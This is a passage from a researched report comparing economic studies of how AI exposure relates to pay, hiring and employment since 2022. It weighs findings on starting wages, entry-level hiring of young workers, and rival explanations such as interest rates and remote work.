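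These figures are shares, and the method can't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. LinkedIn profiles also cover office workers much better than manual workers, though adjusting the sample to match official employment figures gave similar results. A greater limitation is that the data end in 2023 and so mostly concern older prediction software. Legal occupations gained 7.6%, partly because that software was of little use for legal tasks. Language models are more relevant to those tasks, so the gain is weak evidence that lawyers will be safe from them.

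### Why colleagues in the same job fare differently

An occupation's average can also hide opposite results for the people in it. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give the example of two lawyers, one better at processing documents and the other better with clients. In this illustration, which uses invented figures, both lawyers divide their time equally between the two tasks.

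| | Value of an hour on documents | Value of an hour with clients | Average before AI | Average once AI does the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | $150 | $90 | $120 | $90 |
| Lawyer B | $90 | $150 | $120 | $150 |

Both lawyers have the same job title, pay and exposure, but the value of an hour's work falls by a quarter for A and rises by a quarter for B. The example leaves out any change in the price of legal services.

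To estimate such effects for real workers, Freund and Mann needed to know how good people are at each kind of task, which surveys rarely record. They inferred it from the job histories and pay of Americans in a long-running survey that began in 1979. For example, software engineers write code, while economists write both code and prose. If someone has held both jobs, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code, and once that is known, their pay as an economist indicates how well they write prose.

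Freund and Mann sorted O\*NET's tasks into 38 kinds and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on them. One kind takes up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations. If AI learned to do one kind of task, few jobs would therefore disappear, but many would change.

In one simulation, language models take over information processing, which is common in office and administrative jobs. People who chose those jobs because they were good at information processing leave for their next-best occupation and lose a lot of pay. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay and earn more. People who previously lacked the skills that AI now supplies enter these jobs from elsewhere and gain the most.

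In the simulation, average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, although many of the original workers are worse off. Published wages for an occupation describe whoever works in it at the time, so rising pay for clerks could hide the losses of former clerks. Jobs already seem to be changing in this way. Ahn and Carollo (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that, since language models arrived, switching between activities within a job has increased among highly exposed American workers relative to other workers.

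### Forecasts of who gains most

The 2025 simulation held the prices of what each occupation produces fixed, so it left out how lower prices affect sales. Freund and Mann (2026) let these prices change in a later version, where moderate exposure raises workers' pay on average and high exposure lowers it. In that version, social skills also become more valuable and analytical skills less so, and low earners gain more than high earners.

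If these results are right, moderately exposed workers may do better than workers with no exposure, and only the most exposed lose on average. A correlation between exposure and pay can't reveal this pattern because it measures only a straight-line relationship.

In Carpena and Galle's more optimistic forecast, pay rises in every occupation after inflation, and total real income grows by 8.7%. About half of that growth comes from longer hours and a higher employment rate. Pay rises least in administrative services and among scientific technicians, because both are highly exposed and language models can replace people in them fairly easily. Administrative services are clerical and technicians' work is specialised, so the smallest gains are not all at one end of the skill range.

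In this forecast, lower-income groups gain more on average, and people who left high school without a diploma gain most. The correlation between a group's initial income and its gain is −0.27, so a linear relationship with income explains only about 7% of the variation in gains between groups. High earners also gain, so it is hard to call the forecast change a threat to them.

Two models with different structures both predict that AI will narrow the gap between high and low earners, whereas computers widened it. But both rely on exposure ratings like those described earlier, so errors in those ratings would carry over into the predictions. Carpena and Galle also had to take their values for replacement and customer demand from other research, because language models are too new for these values to be estimated directly. In their simulations, real pay can fall for some groups if machines replace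 workers more easily, so their prediction that everyone gains depends on the values they chose.

*Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli et al., 2023), an International Monetary Fund paper, used a simpler correction. It started from AIOE and lowered the scores of occupations in which AI seems more likely to help people than to replace them. This complementarity adjustment is based on O\*NET's descriptions of working conditions, such as responsibility for others and the seriousness of mistakes, and on how much preparation a job requires. Judges and clerks both have high AIOE scores, but the adjustment lowers the judges' scores much more.

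The adjustment for complementarity mainly affects high earners. They are more likely than others to work in highly exposed occupations, but those occupations also tend to have high complementarity. The adjustment therefore brings their exposure closer to that of lower-paid workers and makes clerks' exposure stand out more.

This supports the view that clerks are at greater risk than senior professionals, but it assumes that employers, courts and patients will continue to want a person in charge. That person could still end up overseeing much less work or fewer junior colleagues. The adjustment also doesn't account for demand, and a judge's workload doesn't respond to prices the way a software company's does.

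### When the most exposed would lose the most

Higher exposure is most likely to mean larger pay losses when AI takes over the tasks that few other people could do, and when customers buy little more as the price falls. Losses are also more likely when AI affects most of the job, because workers then have few other tasks to move to. This describes some specialists, such as a translator of routine documents whose clients don't need more translations, much better than it describes a surgeon or a trial lawyer.

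Machines have hurt skilled workers first in the past. Factories wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting in Britain quite quickly after 1815, according to a history that Autor and Thompson quote. The artisans had spent years learning these trades, and the factories replaced them with machines and less skilled workers. Working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising.

A profession whose pay is rising because of AI could still be close to a large fall in pay. In the model from *Expertise*, machines take over tasks in order of difficulty. A specialist's pay rises as machines take over the easier tasks, because the specialist gets more done. When machines can also do the hardest task, anyone can do what remains, and pay drops suddenly to the level of unskilled work.

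Language models don't learn tasks in such a neat order, so real pay would probably fall less abruptly. In the economic model, every job also keeps some simple tasks that only people can do. Employment collapsed in four occupations that Autor and Thompson identify as exceptions, including telephone operators and some textile machine operators. If AI came to do nearly all of a specialist's tasks, telephone operators would be a better comparison than inventory clerks, whose jobs became worse paid but much more common.

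Working with AI may only delay this. For a short time, teams of people and computers played better chess than either did alone, but computers soon improved so much that human partners no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think the same may be happening in customer service. Programming is probably the specialised field closest to this point, because models are improving quickly at long software tasks.

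New kinds of work could replace some of what specialists lose. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But the new jobs usually go to different people. Autor and Thompson note that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and they doubt that radiologists who lose work to AI will become AI researchers.

Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which AI and machines do every kind of work better and more cheaply than people. Most people would then have nothing to sell, whereas labour now receives roughly 60% of income in industrialised economies. They were highly confident that most adults would still be working in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

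If AI instead learned to do nearly all desk work while robots remained poor at physical work, specialists would lose more pay than cleaners or builders because they earn more to begin with. But manual workers could lose pay too, because former office workers would compete for jobs such as driving and care work. Pay in those jobs would fall unless demand for the services grew quickly enough. Jobs that require an apprenticeship, such as electrician, would be better protected at first because newcomers would need years to qualify.

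## Pay in exposed occupations since 2022

Several teams have compared pay in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, and their results conflict. One found that weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by $89 relative to less exposed ones, two found that pay fell behind by roughly 5% to 7%, and others found no difference. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different workers' pay and used different comparison groups.

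### A rise in weekly earnings

The $89 estimate comes from Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. They used a monthly survey of American households from January 2010 to August 2025. They calculated the share of each occupation's O\*NET tasks that appeared in Claude conversations and counted occupations above the median as exposed.

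Ordinary difference-in-differences gives misleading results if earnings in the two groups were already following different trends. Chen, Kane and colleagues therefore built a synthetic comparison group for each exposed occupation, using a weighted mix of less exposed occupations whose combined earnings had tracked that occupation's before ChatGPT. They also gave more weight to the months before ChatGPT that best predicted later pay in the less exposed occupations.

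Suppose that in the years before ChatGPT, weekly pay rose by $100 in an exposed occupation, $40 in unexposed occupation A and $120 in unexposed occupation B. A weighted average of pay in A and B, with one quarter of the weight on A and three quarters on B, also rose by $100. If pay then rises by $20 in A and $40 in B, the weighted average rises by $35. If pay in the exposed occupation rises by $75 over the same period, the estimated effect of exposure is the difference, $40 a week.

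The average effect on earnings across exposed occupations was a gain of $89 a week in 2010 prices, though earnings fell in some of them. Unemployment barely changed. Chen, Kane and colleagues conclude that language models made these workers more productive and raised demand for their work. They did not break the result down by pay level.

A change in the survey may explain part of the rise. Until March 2024, the survey capped recorded earnings at $2,884 a week. Since April 2024, it has recorded the highest earners at the average for the top 3%. If one worker in 20 in an exposed occupation earned more than the old cap, and the new rule records these workers at $5,000, the occupation's average recorded pay rises by about $106 a week, or roughly $73 in 2010 prices, even if nobody's actual pay changed. Exposed occupations have more high earners, and their recorded pay rose sharply in 2024 and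 2025. Chen, Kane and colleagues mention the new rule but describe no correction for it.

Measuring the effect in dollars also makes raises look larger in well-paid occupations. If everyone gets a 5% raise, a person on $1,200 a week gains $60 and a person on $800 gains $40. Matching occupations on their past earnings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### A fall in 11 highly exposed occupations

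*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment company Apollo, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It combined official wage data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 with Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. Only 11 occupations scored at least 0.5, the paper's cut-off for high exposure. These occupations employ about 5.8 million people and include computer programmers, financial analysts, customer service representatives and data entry keyers.

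From 2023, real pay growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower than in other occupations, with no clear difference in employment. Edlich and Slok infer that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. Slok had not been arguing for this result, and in April 2026 he wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", according to *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

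They also estimated the effect separately for four groups of occupations, sorted by average pay before 2023. The confidence intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Pay group | Estimated effect on real pay | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −10.7% | −16.8% to −4.6% |
| Second quarter | −5.7% | −14.2% to +2.8% |
| Third quarter | −4.1% | −8.5% to +0.4% |
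| Highest quarter | −2.8% | −8.3% to +2.6% |

The estimated loss shrinks as pay rises, and only the lowest-paid quarter's interval excludes zero. But the highest-paid quarter's interval includes losses of up to 8%, so the data don't show that high earners avoided a loss. The difference between the two quarters' estimates falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The overall result depends heavily on the exposure cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the loss is only 1.9%, and with 0.6 it is 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. If more exposure meant a larger loss, the 0.6 cut-off should give the largest estimate.

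Edlich and Slok also list the change in real pay for each occupation between 2022 and 2024. On a simple average, real pay fell by 0.9% in the 11 exposed occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321. This gap of 1.3 points is far smaller than the main estimate of 6.7%, which compares average pay in 2023–2025 with average pay in 2015–2022 and so may include differences that arose before ChatGPT as well as any that appeared in 2025. Among the 11, real pay fell by 6.1% for programmers but rose by 2.6% for customer service representatives and 3.2% for data entry keyers. These changes don't suggest that the low-paid lost most.

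Another result casts doubt on the breakdowns. Edlich and Slok report an estimate for blue-collar workers, but none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar, so they could not have obtained it by comparing high with low exposure. They may have used the exposure scores themselves for the separate groups. The 10.7% loss would then describe a move from a score of 0 to a score of 1, and the real losses would be smaller because the highest actual score is 0.745.

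Other economists have questioned whether AI caused the gap. *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises three of their views from a CNBC report. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute thinks AI could hold down pay in some jobs, but considers the Apollo sample too small to be convincing. He adds that if AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings on other kinds of work. That would raise pay for those kinds of work, and the exposed occupations would fall behind partly for that reason.

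Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed pay in any industry or group, though he thinks evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs is growing. He expects AI to eventually affect pay more than employment in the United States, because it has a flexible labour market and a weak safety net. David Autor argues that exposure alone can't predict pay.

The same report notes that technology companies hired too many people after the pandemic and then cut back, which could have lowered programmers' pay even without AI. According to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026), the comparison group is also a problem because building data centres has increased demand for electricians and construction workers, who have low exposure. AI would then be widening the pay gap by raising pay in the trades without reducing programmers' pay.

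### Starting pay and moves between jobs

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) addresses some of these objections by comparing more similar workers. It studies office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services, using the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. It estimates the effect of moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure, rather than dividing occupations into two groups.

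One study used official data on 431 occupations to compare occupations in the same industry and year. By this measure, real median hourly pay in highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower in 2024 and 4.9% lower in 2025 than it would otherwise have been. Employment showed no clear change.

The size of this effect depends on how the data are weighted. The main analysis gives more weight to occupations whose exposure is unusual for their type of work, to make high- and low-exposure occupations more alike in other respects. With this weighting, the average loss since 2022 is about 4.6%. Without it, the loss is about 1.3%, which is still statistically significant.

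Their second source was Revelio, a database of online professional profiles and job advertisements that runs to June 2026. They used it to compare occupations within the same company and year. Starting pay in highly exposed occupations was 10.8% lower by 2026, and advertised pay was 8.7% lower. Pay for new positions can change faster than pay for everyone already employed, which may be why these losses are larger. Revelio partly estimates starting pay from other information, but advertised pay comes directly from employers.

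Comparing jobs within one company removes the effect of company-wide cutbacks, including many of those after the technology hiring boom, but not the effect of a fall in demand for programmers in particular. Azar and colleagues therefore also compared jobs within the same official occupation, which can contain several O\*NET specialities with different exposure. They counted a company as more exposed if its staff worked in the more exposed specialities before ChatGPT. The estimated fall in pay did not shrink in this comparison, and adjusting for remote work made little difference.

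Starting pay fell most for junior positions, where it was 7.5% lower by 2026. It was 3.2% lower for mid-level positions and an estimated 1.8% lower for senior ones, though the senior estimate was not statistically significant. Pay fell for juniors in every age group, most of all for those over 40. In mid-level positions, it fell mainly for people under 40. There was no clear fall in pay for senior workers of any age.

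The overall fall of 10.8% is larger than the fall at any of the three levels, so something else must contribute to it. Hiring may have shifted towards lower-paid levels, or pay may have changed for top executives, whom the breakdown leaves out.

People in highly exposed jobs also became less likely to change employers. The share who moved directly to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, while the share who left work altogether barely changed. Job moves fell at every seniority level and age, including among senior workers whose pay had not clearly fallen. In official data, Ahn and Carollo likewise found that job switching fell more among highly exposed workers. They also found that AI's positive effect on pay growth weakened markedly after language models arrived.

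When workers change employers less often, pay can fall without anyone losing a job, because an offer from another employer is one of the main ways to get a raise. Azar and colleagues tested this by measuring how much advertised pay affected departures. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, 1% higher pay was associated with about 5.2% fewer departures before ChatGPT and 2.9% fewer afterwards. In the least exposed fifth, the figure fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. Employers of highly exposed workers can therefore pay less and lose fewer of them than they would have before ChatGPT. The estimates don't show whether the change happened because companies want less of the work or because they have become choosier about whom they hire.

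People who listed AI skills in their profiles had starting pay roughly 8% to 9% higher than comparable colleagues, but starting pay fell more in jobs where these skills became common. AI skills may help a candidate stand out even as pay for the job falls. More ambitious people may also be more likely to list these skills, which could explain some of the pay difference.

### Studies that found no clear change

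The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that pay growth since autumn 2022 barely varied with AI exposure across 205 occupations. Pay in the most exposed tenth of industries grew by 8.5%, compared with 7.5% nationally, and pay in computer systems design grew by 16.7%. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation.

Average pay can rise because a company has stopped hiring beginners. Suppose a team has one programmer on $150,000 and another on $70,000, an average of $110,000. If the junior programmer leaves and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to $150,000 without anyone getting a raise. This may explain part of the pay growth in computer systems design, where employment has lagged behind the rest of the economy.

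*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (originally titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked survey answers from Danish workers in 11 occupations to employment records. Chen, Kane and colleagues summarise its finding as that AI raised productivity but had no significant effect on earnings or hours. They also cite a study of American payroll records from the company ADP, which found little difference in pay changes between more and less exposed jobs.

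| Study | Pay measured | Comparison | Result for exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kane and colleagues | Weekly earnings, to August 2025 | More exposed half of occupations and a mix of less exposed ones | +$89 a week |
| Edlich and Slok | Average real pay, to 2025 | 11 occupations and 310 others | −6.7% |
| Azar and colleagues, official data | Median hourly pay, to 2025 | High and low exposure in the same industry | −4.9% |
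| Azar and colleagues, Revelio | Starting pay, to June 2026 | High and low exposure in the same company | −10.8% |
| Dallas Fed | Pay growth since autumn 2022 | 205 occupations | No relationship |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings in Denmark | Workers in 11 occupations | No significant effect |

Some of these results are compatible. If companies offer new staff less but leave existing pay alone, starting pay falls immediately while the average for all employees hardly changes. Weekly earnings can also rise without a rise in hourly pay if people work longer hours. But Edlich and Slok report a fall and the Dallas Fed reports a flat line, even though both look at average pay across American occupations. The choice of which occupations count as exposed probably explains much of that difference.

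The fall in starting pay seems the best-supported negative result because it appears both in comparisons within companies and in advertised pay. Starting pay fell only relative to pay in less exposed jobs.

### Specialists and lower-paid workers

Where researchers found losses in exposed occupations, the estimates were larger for junior or low-paid workers than for senior or well-paid ones. The Dallas Fed may have found something similar, since 凤凰网 reports that the bank's February 2026 analysis showed more pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience. We would expect the reverse if AI mainly threatened the highest-paid specialists. The pattern fits the idea that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than judgement built up over years.

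These breakdowns mostly compare exposed workers with one another, such as junior and senior analysts, so they provide little evidence about cleaners or roofers. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Chicago Fed working paper, includes such jobs. It tracks pay and employment from 2019 to 2024 in occupations from the top 40 and bottom 40 of Microsoft's list.

Average pay rose by 21.7% in the occupations with the highest Microsoft scores and by about 25% in those with the lowest. Employment rose by 4% in the high-scoring group and fell by 1% in the low-scoring group. Broady and colleagues don't mention adjusting for inflation, and American consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over the period, so real pay in the high-scoring group probably didn't grow.

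Until 2022, pay grew by about 13% in the high-scoring group and 4% in the low-scoring one. Over the next two years the pattern reversed, with growth of 7% in the high-scoring group and 21% in the low-scoring one. The five-year totals don't show this reversal. It coincided with the arrival of language models, but Broady and colleagues suggest other reasons, including inflation and a shortage of manual and service workers. The low-scoring group also includes oral surgeons, whose pay rose by 52%. If every occupation has equal weight in the average, a few such jobs could account for much of the group's increase.

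Broady and colleagues also sorted 70 of these occupations by Frey and Osborne's older estimates of automation risk. Pay rose by 26% in the high-risk group, 21% in the moderate-risk group and 22% in the low-risk group. The high-risk group includes fashion and other models, whose pay rose by 124%. Without them, the group's increase is about 23%, close to that of the other two. Employment fell by 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, and grew by 8% in the low-risk group. The older estimates therefore separated growing occupations from shrinking ones fairly well, but did not predict pay.

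Single occupations allow a rough comparison between the kinds of work at issue.

| Occupation | Kind of work | Change in pay, 2019–2024 | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management analysts | Specialised office work | +20% | +26% |
| Mathematicians | Specialised office work | +14% | −16% |
| Interpreters and translators | Specialised language work | +14% | −9% |
| Customer service representatives | Routine office work | +22% | −7% |
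| Telemarketers | Routine office work | +22% | −51% |
| Dishwashers | Repetitive manual work | +36% | −8% |
| Housekeeping cleaners | Manual work | +35% | −8% |
| Roofers | Hazardous manual work | +25% | +5% |
| Hazardous materials removal workers | Hazardous manual work | +17% | +14% |

Pay for dishwashers and cleaners rose much faster than pay for the three specialised occupations, so the specialists lost ground in relative terms, though they remain far better paid. However, the period begins three years before ChatGPT, and employers competed hard for low-paid workers after the pandemic. Among hazardous occupations, roofers' pay grew faster than the specialists', while pay for hazardous materials workers grew more slowly than management analysts'. Telemarketers' pay kept up with that of customer service representatives even though half of telemarketing jobs disappeared, so most of the damage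 to an occupation may not show up in pay.

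## Hiring and employment since 2022

An employer that needs fewer people can leave vacancies unfilled without cutting anyone's pay, so losses may appear in employment records but not in pay records. American payroll data show a fall in the number of young people working in exposed occupations since 2022, but no comparable fall among experienced workers. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused.

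### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into fifths by GPT-4's beta ratings and measures how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

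Employment at these firms has grown by about 6% overall since 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed fifths is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

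The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths. It covers only firms that have been in the data since 2018.

| Age | Unadjusted gap | Gap after adjusting for the share of graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

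Only the unadjusted gap for the youngest group is clearly different from zero. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates halves that gap. The smaller figure is the better estimate if graduates' jobs suffered for a separate reason, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. But if AI is best at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

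The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. Most of the people affected are therefore applicants who didn't get a job rather than workers whom AI replaced. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

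### Why the headline figure changed

Many articles quote a fall of 16%, which comes from the November 2025 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. That estimate controlled for anything that affected a whole firm at once by comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm and month. If a software company loses customers and cuts every kind of job by 10%, the estimate excludes that cut because it isn't evidence about AI's effect.

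The newer figure of 19% has no such control, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 16%. By the newer measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The estimate with the control became weaker after Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in many missing occupation codes (about 30% of the sample had no job title). Under the rules of the August 2025 version, the fall in the most exposed fifth is now about 5% instead of 11% and no longer statistically significant. The fall in the second most exposed fifth is about 12% and still significant. With looser rules about which firms to include, the falls are about 7% and 11%, both significant. If exposure caused the decline, we would expect the most exposed fifth to show the larger fall.

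The payroll sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations, and too few restaurants and shops, to match the country as a whole. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, which is not clearly different from zero. In the payroll data it was 13.2 points.

The two sources agree on professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 21.3 and 23.1 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than unexposed ones. Part of that difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The evidence is therefore stronger for a loss of entry-level jobs in offices such as banks and consultancies than for a national loss of 19%.

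### Automating use and book knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether how people use AI matters. For each occupation, they measured the shares of related Claude conversations that counted as automating and augmenting use, then estimated the effects of both shares and total usage together.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, automating use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 10% lower employment growth. Growth was about 4% lower for those aged 26 to 30 and less than 1% lower for those over 40. Augmenting use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but among workers aged 41 to 49, a level one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth. Later data on Claude usage gave similar results.

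This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slowdown in office hiring wouldn't obviously follow the way people use Claude. But causation could also run the other way, since a team that has stopped hiring juniors for some other reason may give Claude more of the tasks juniors used to do.

The age pattern could also arise because AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than experience. To test this, the researchers had a language model score 7,514 job titles on both kinds of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on experience. After accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation, only the second result remains significant.

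### Juniors, clerks and senior specialists

These results don't fit the claim that AI mainly threatens highly paid specialists. Within exposed occupations, the loss falls on juniors, who usually earn less than the specialists above them. But a junior analyst who can't find a first job may never become a senior one, so specialist employment could fall later too. Senior specialists might gain for a time if fewer juniors advance to compete with them.

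The payroll data also suggest that the link between exposure and young people's employment is at least as strong outside graduate professions. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed jobs. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed ones, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. The exposed jobs in these occupations are presumably mostly clerical and customer service work, and experience seems to protect workers in them less than it protects graduates.

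Young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's, because more of them work in the exposed jobs that are shrinking.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* rated the exposure to generative AI of tasks in about 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. On average, senior positions were more exposed than junior ones, and employers changed their senior hiring earlier, mainly by advertising fewer of the most exposed kinds of position. Employers also rewrote junior positions to include tasks that were less exposed.

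Across all levels, shifts in which jobs employers advertised explained 52% of the fall in exposure after mid-2023, changes within jobs explained about 39%, and the combination of the two explained the rest. Employers may therefore be adjusting senior work too, in ways that employee counts by age don't show.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The most basic objection to blaming AI is that exposed occupations were already in trouble. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* used monthly unemployment insurance records to calculate the ratio of claimants to employed people in each broad occupational group. In exposed groups, the risk of claiming began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off after the release. In a few states, including California and Washington, it rose further among computing workers.

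Unemployment claims are a poor measure of a fall in hiring, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim. So the same paper also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap too had opened before late 2022. Because the LinkedIn evidence covers new graduates directly, it challenges the payroll study more seriously than the claims data do.

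Yet graduates whose courses covered more material that language models can handle found their first jobs faster after ChatGPT's release. The researchers used university syllabuses to infer what these graduates had studied. If employers had simply stopped paying for such skills, we would expect the graduates to have taken longer to find work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that part of the decline began earlier. In their data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose sharply relative to the least exposed during the pandemic. By mid-2020 this relative employment was 13 points above its 2018 and 2019 level, and it has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the pandemic rise, and a return to normal explains them well. It doesn't explain the other 17, which took relative employment below its old level.

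The early timing of the 2023 losses is still evidence against AI as their cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that when they control for changes affecting whole firms, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They conclude that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier decline.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used government records on hiring by industry and found that more exposed industries in most sectors hired fewer people at the start of their careers. Some trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic, but hiring of young people to fill vacated jobs dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. Few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot that quickly. Some may have held back on hiring because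 they expected AI to improve, or something else may have changed around the same time.

### Interest rates and a slow job market

In a dataset of 238 million job advertisements, vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the most plausible cause is higher interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. About 38% of workers in the most exposed group are in information, finance or professional services, which the two economists consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth.

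They also point out that a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group even if it applies equally to all ages. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest group, while no new 22-year-olds join it, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, from 400 to 300. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues replace those who move out of it.

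A hiring freeze could also produce the age pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that AI replaces juniors. But a freeze can't fully explain it, because the payroll data show a similar gap in occupations where workers typically don't have degrees. Those workers often start before 22, so a freeze should affect the group aged 22 to 25 less there.

The timing of AI adoption supports Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument for roughly the first year. Nearly half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

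It is less certain that exposed occupations are more sensitive to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how much employment in each occupation had responded to earlier rate changes, and found that exposed occupations were on average less sensitive. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing and has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap for young workers almost unchanged, at 17.8 points instead of 17.9. However, the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020, mainly reflect industries that produce goods, and don't distinguish young workers from others.

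Evidence from unemployment claims points the other way. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* finds that the claim rates of exposed and unexposed groups moved closer together as interest rates rose. Once the paper accounts for this relationship, exposure after ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more about claim rates. But because there is only one national interest rate, anything else that hit office work in 2022 and persisted could produce the same pattern.

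Interest rates have since stabilised and fallen, while the payroll gap for young workers has kept growing. Higher rates could have started the decline, but they are a weaker explanation for its continuation. A slow job market may still be contributing. According to the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), firms have been hiring and dismissing few people, which hurts newcomers most because they depend on new vacancies.

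### Remote work

Working from home became common during the pandemic and has remained so. It can make juniors less attractive to hire, because they take more effort to supervise and learn more slowly without colleagues nearby. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this explanation against the AI explanation, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

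The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for remote work and AI exposure, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between the two is 0.77.

Suppose remote work lowers the share of juniors among new hires by 2 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure to it, and AI has no effect. If we treat 0.77 as an ordinary correlation, occupations one standard deviation higher in AI exposure are on average 0.77 standard deviations higher in exposure to remote work. A study that looks only at AI would then find a fall of 0.77 × 2, or about 1.5 points, and wrongly attribute it to AI. If AI caused the whole decline instead, a study that looks only at remote work would wrongly attribute a fall to remote work.

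Including both AI exposure and remote work in one analysis can separate their effects, but only by relying on occupations where the two differ. For example, bank tellers and receptionists are highly exposed to AI but usually work in person, while family therapists and lawyers can often work remotely but have relatively low exposure. If these occupations are unusual in some other way, the analysis can identify the wrong cause.

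The table shows the change in the share of juniors among new hires, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. Lambert and Schindler compare 2023–2025 with earlier years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to their American payroll data and compare 2025 with 2019.

| Exposure | Lambert and Schindler | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI, on its own | −1.34 | −1.06 |
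| Remote work, on its own | −1.69 | −0.32 |
| AI, adjusted for remote work | −0.41 | −1.52 |
| Remote work, adjusted for AI | −1.42 | +0.59 |

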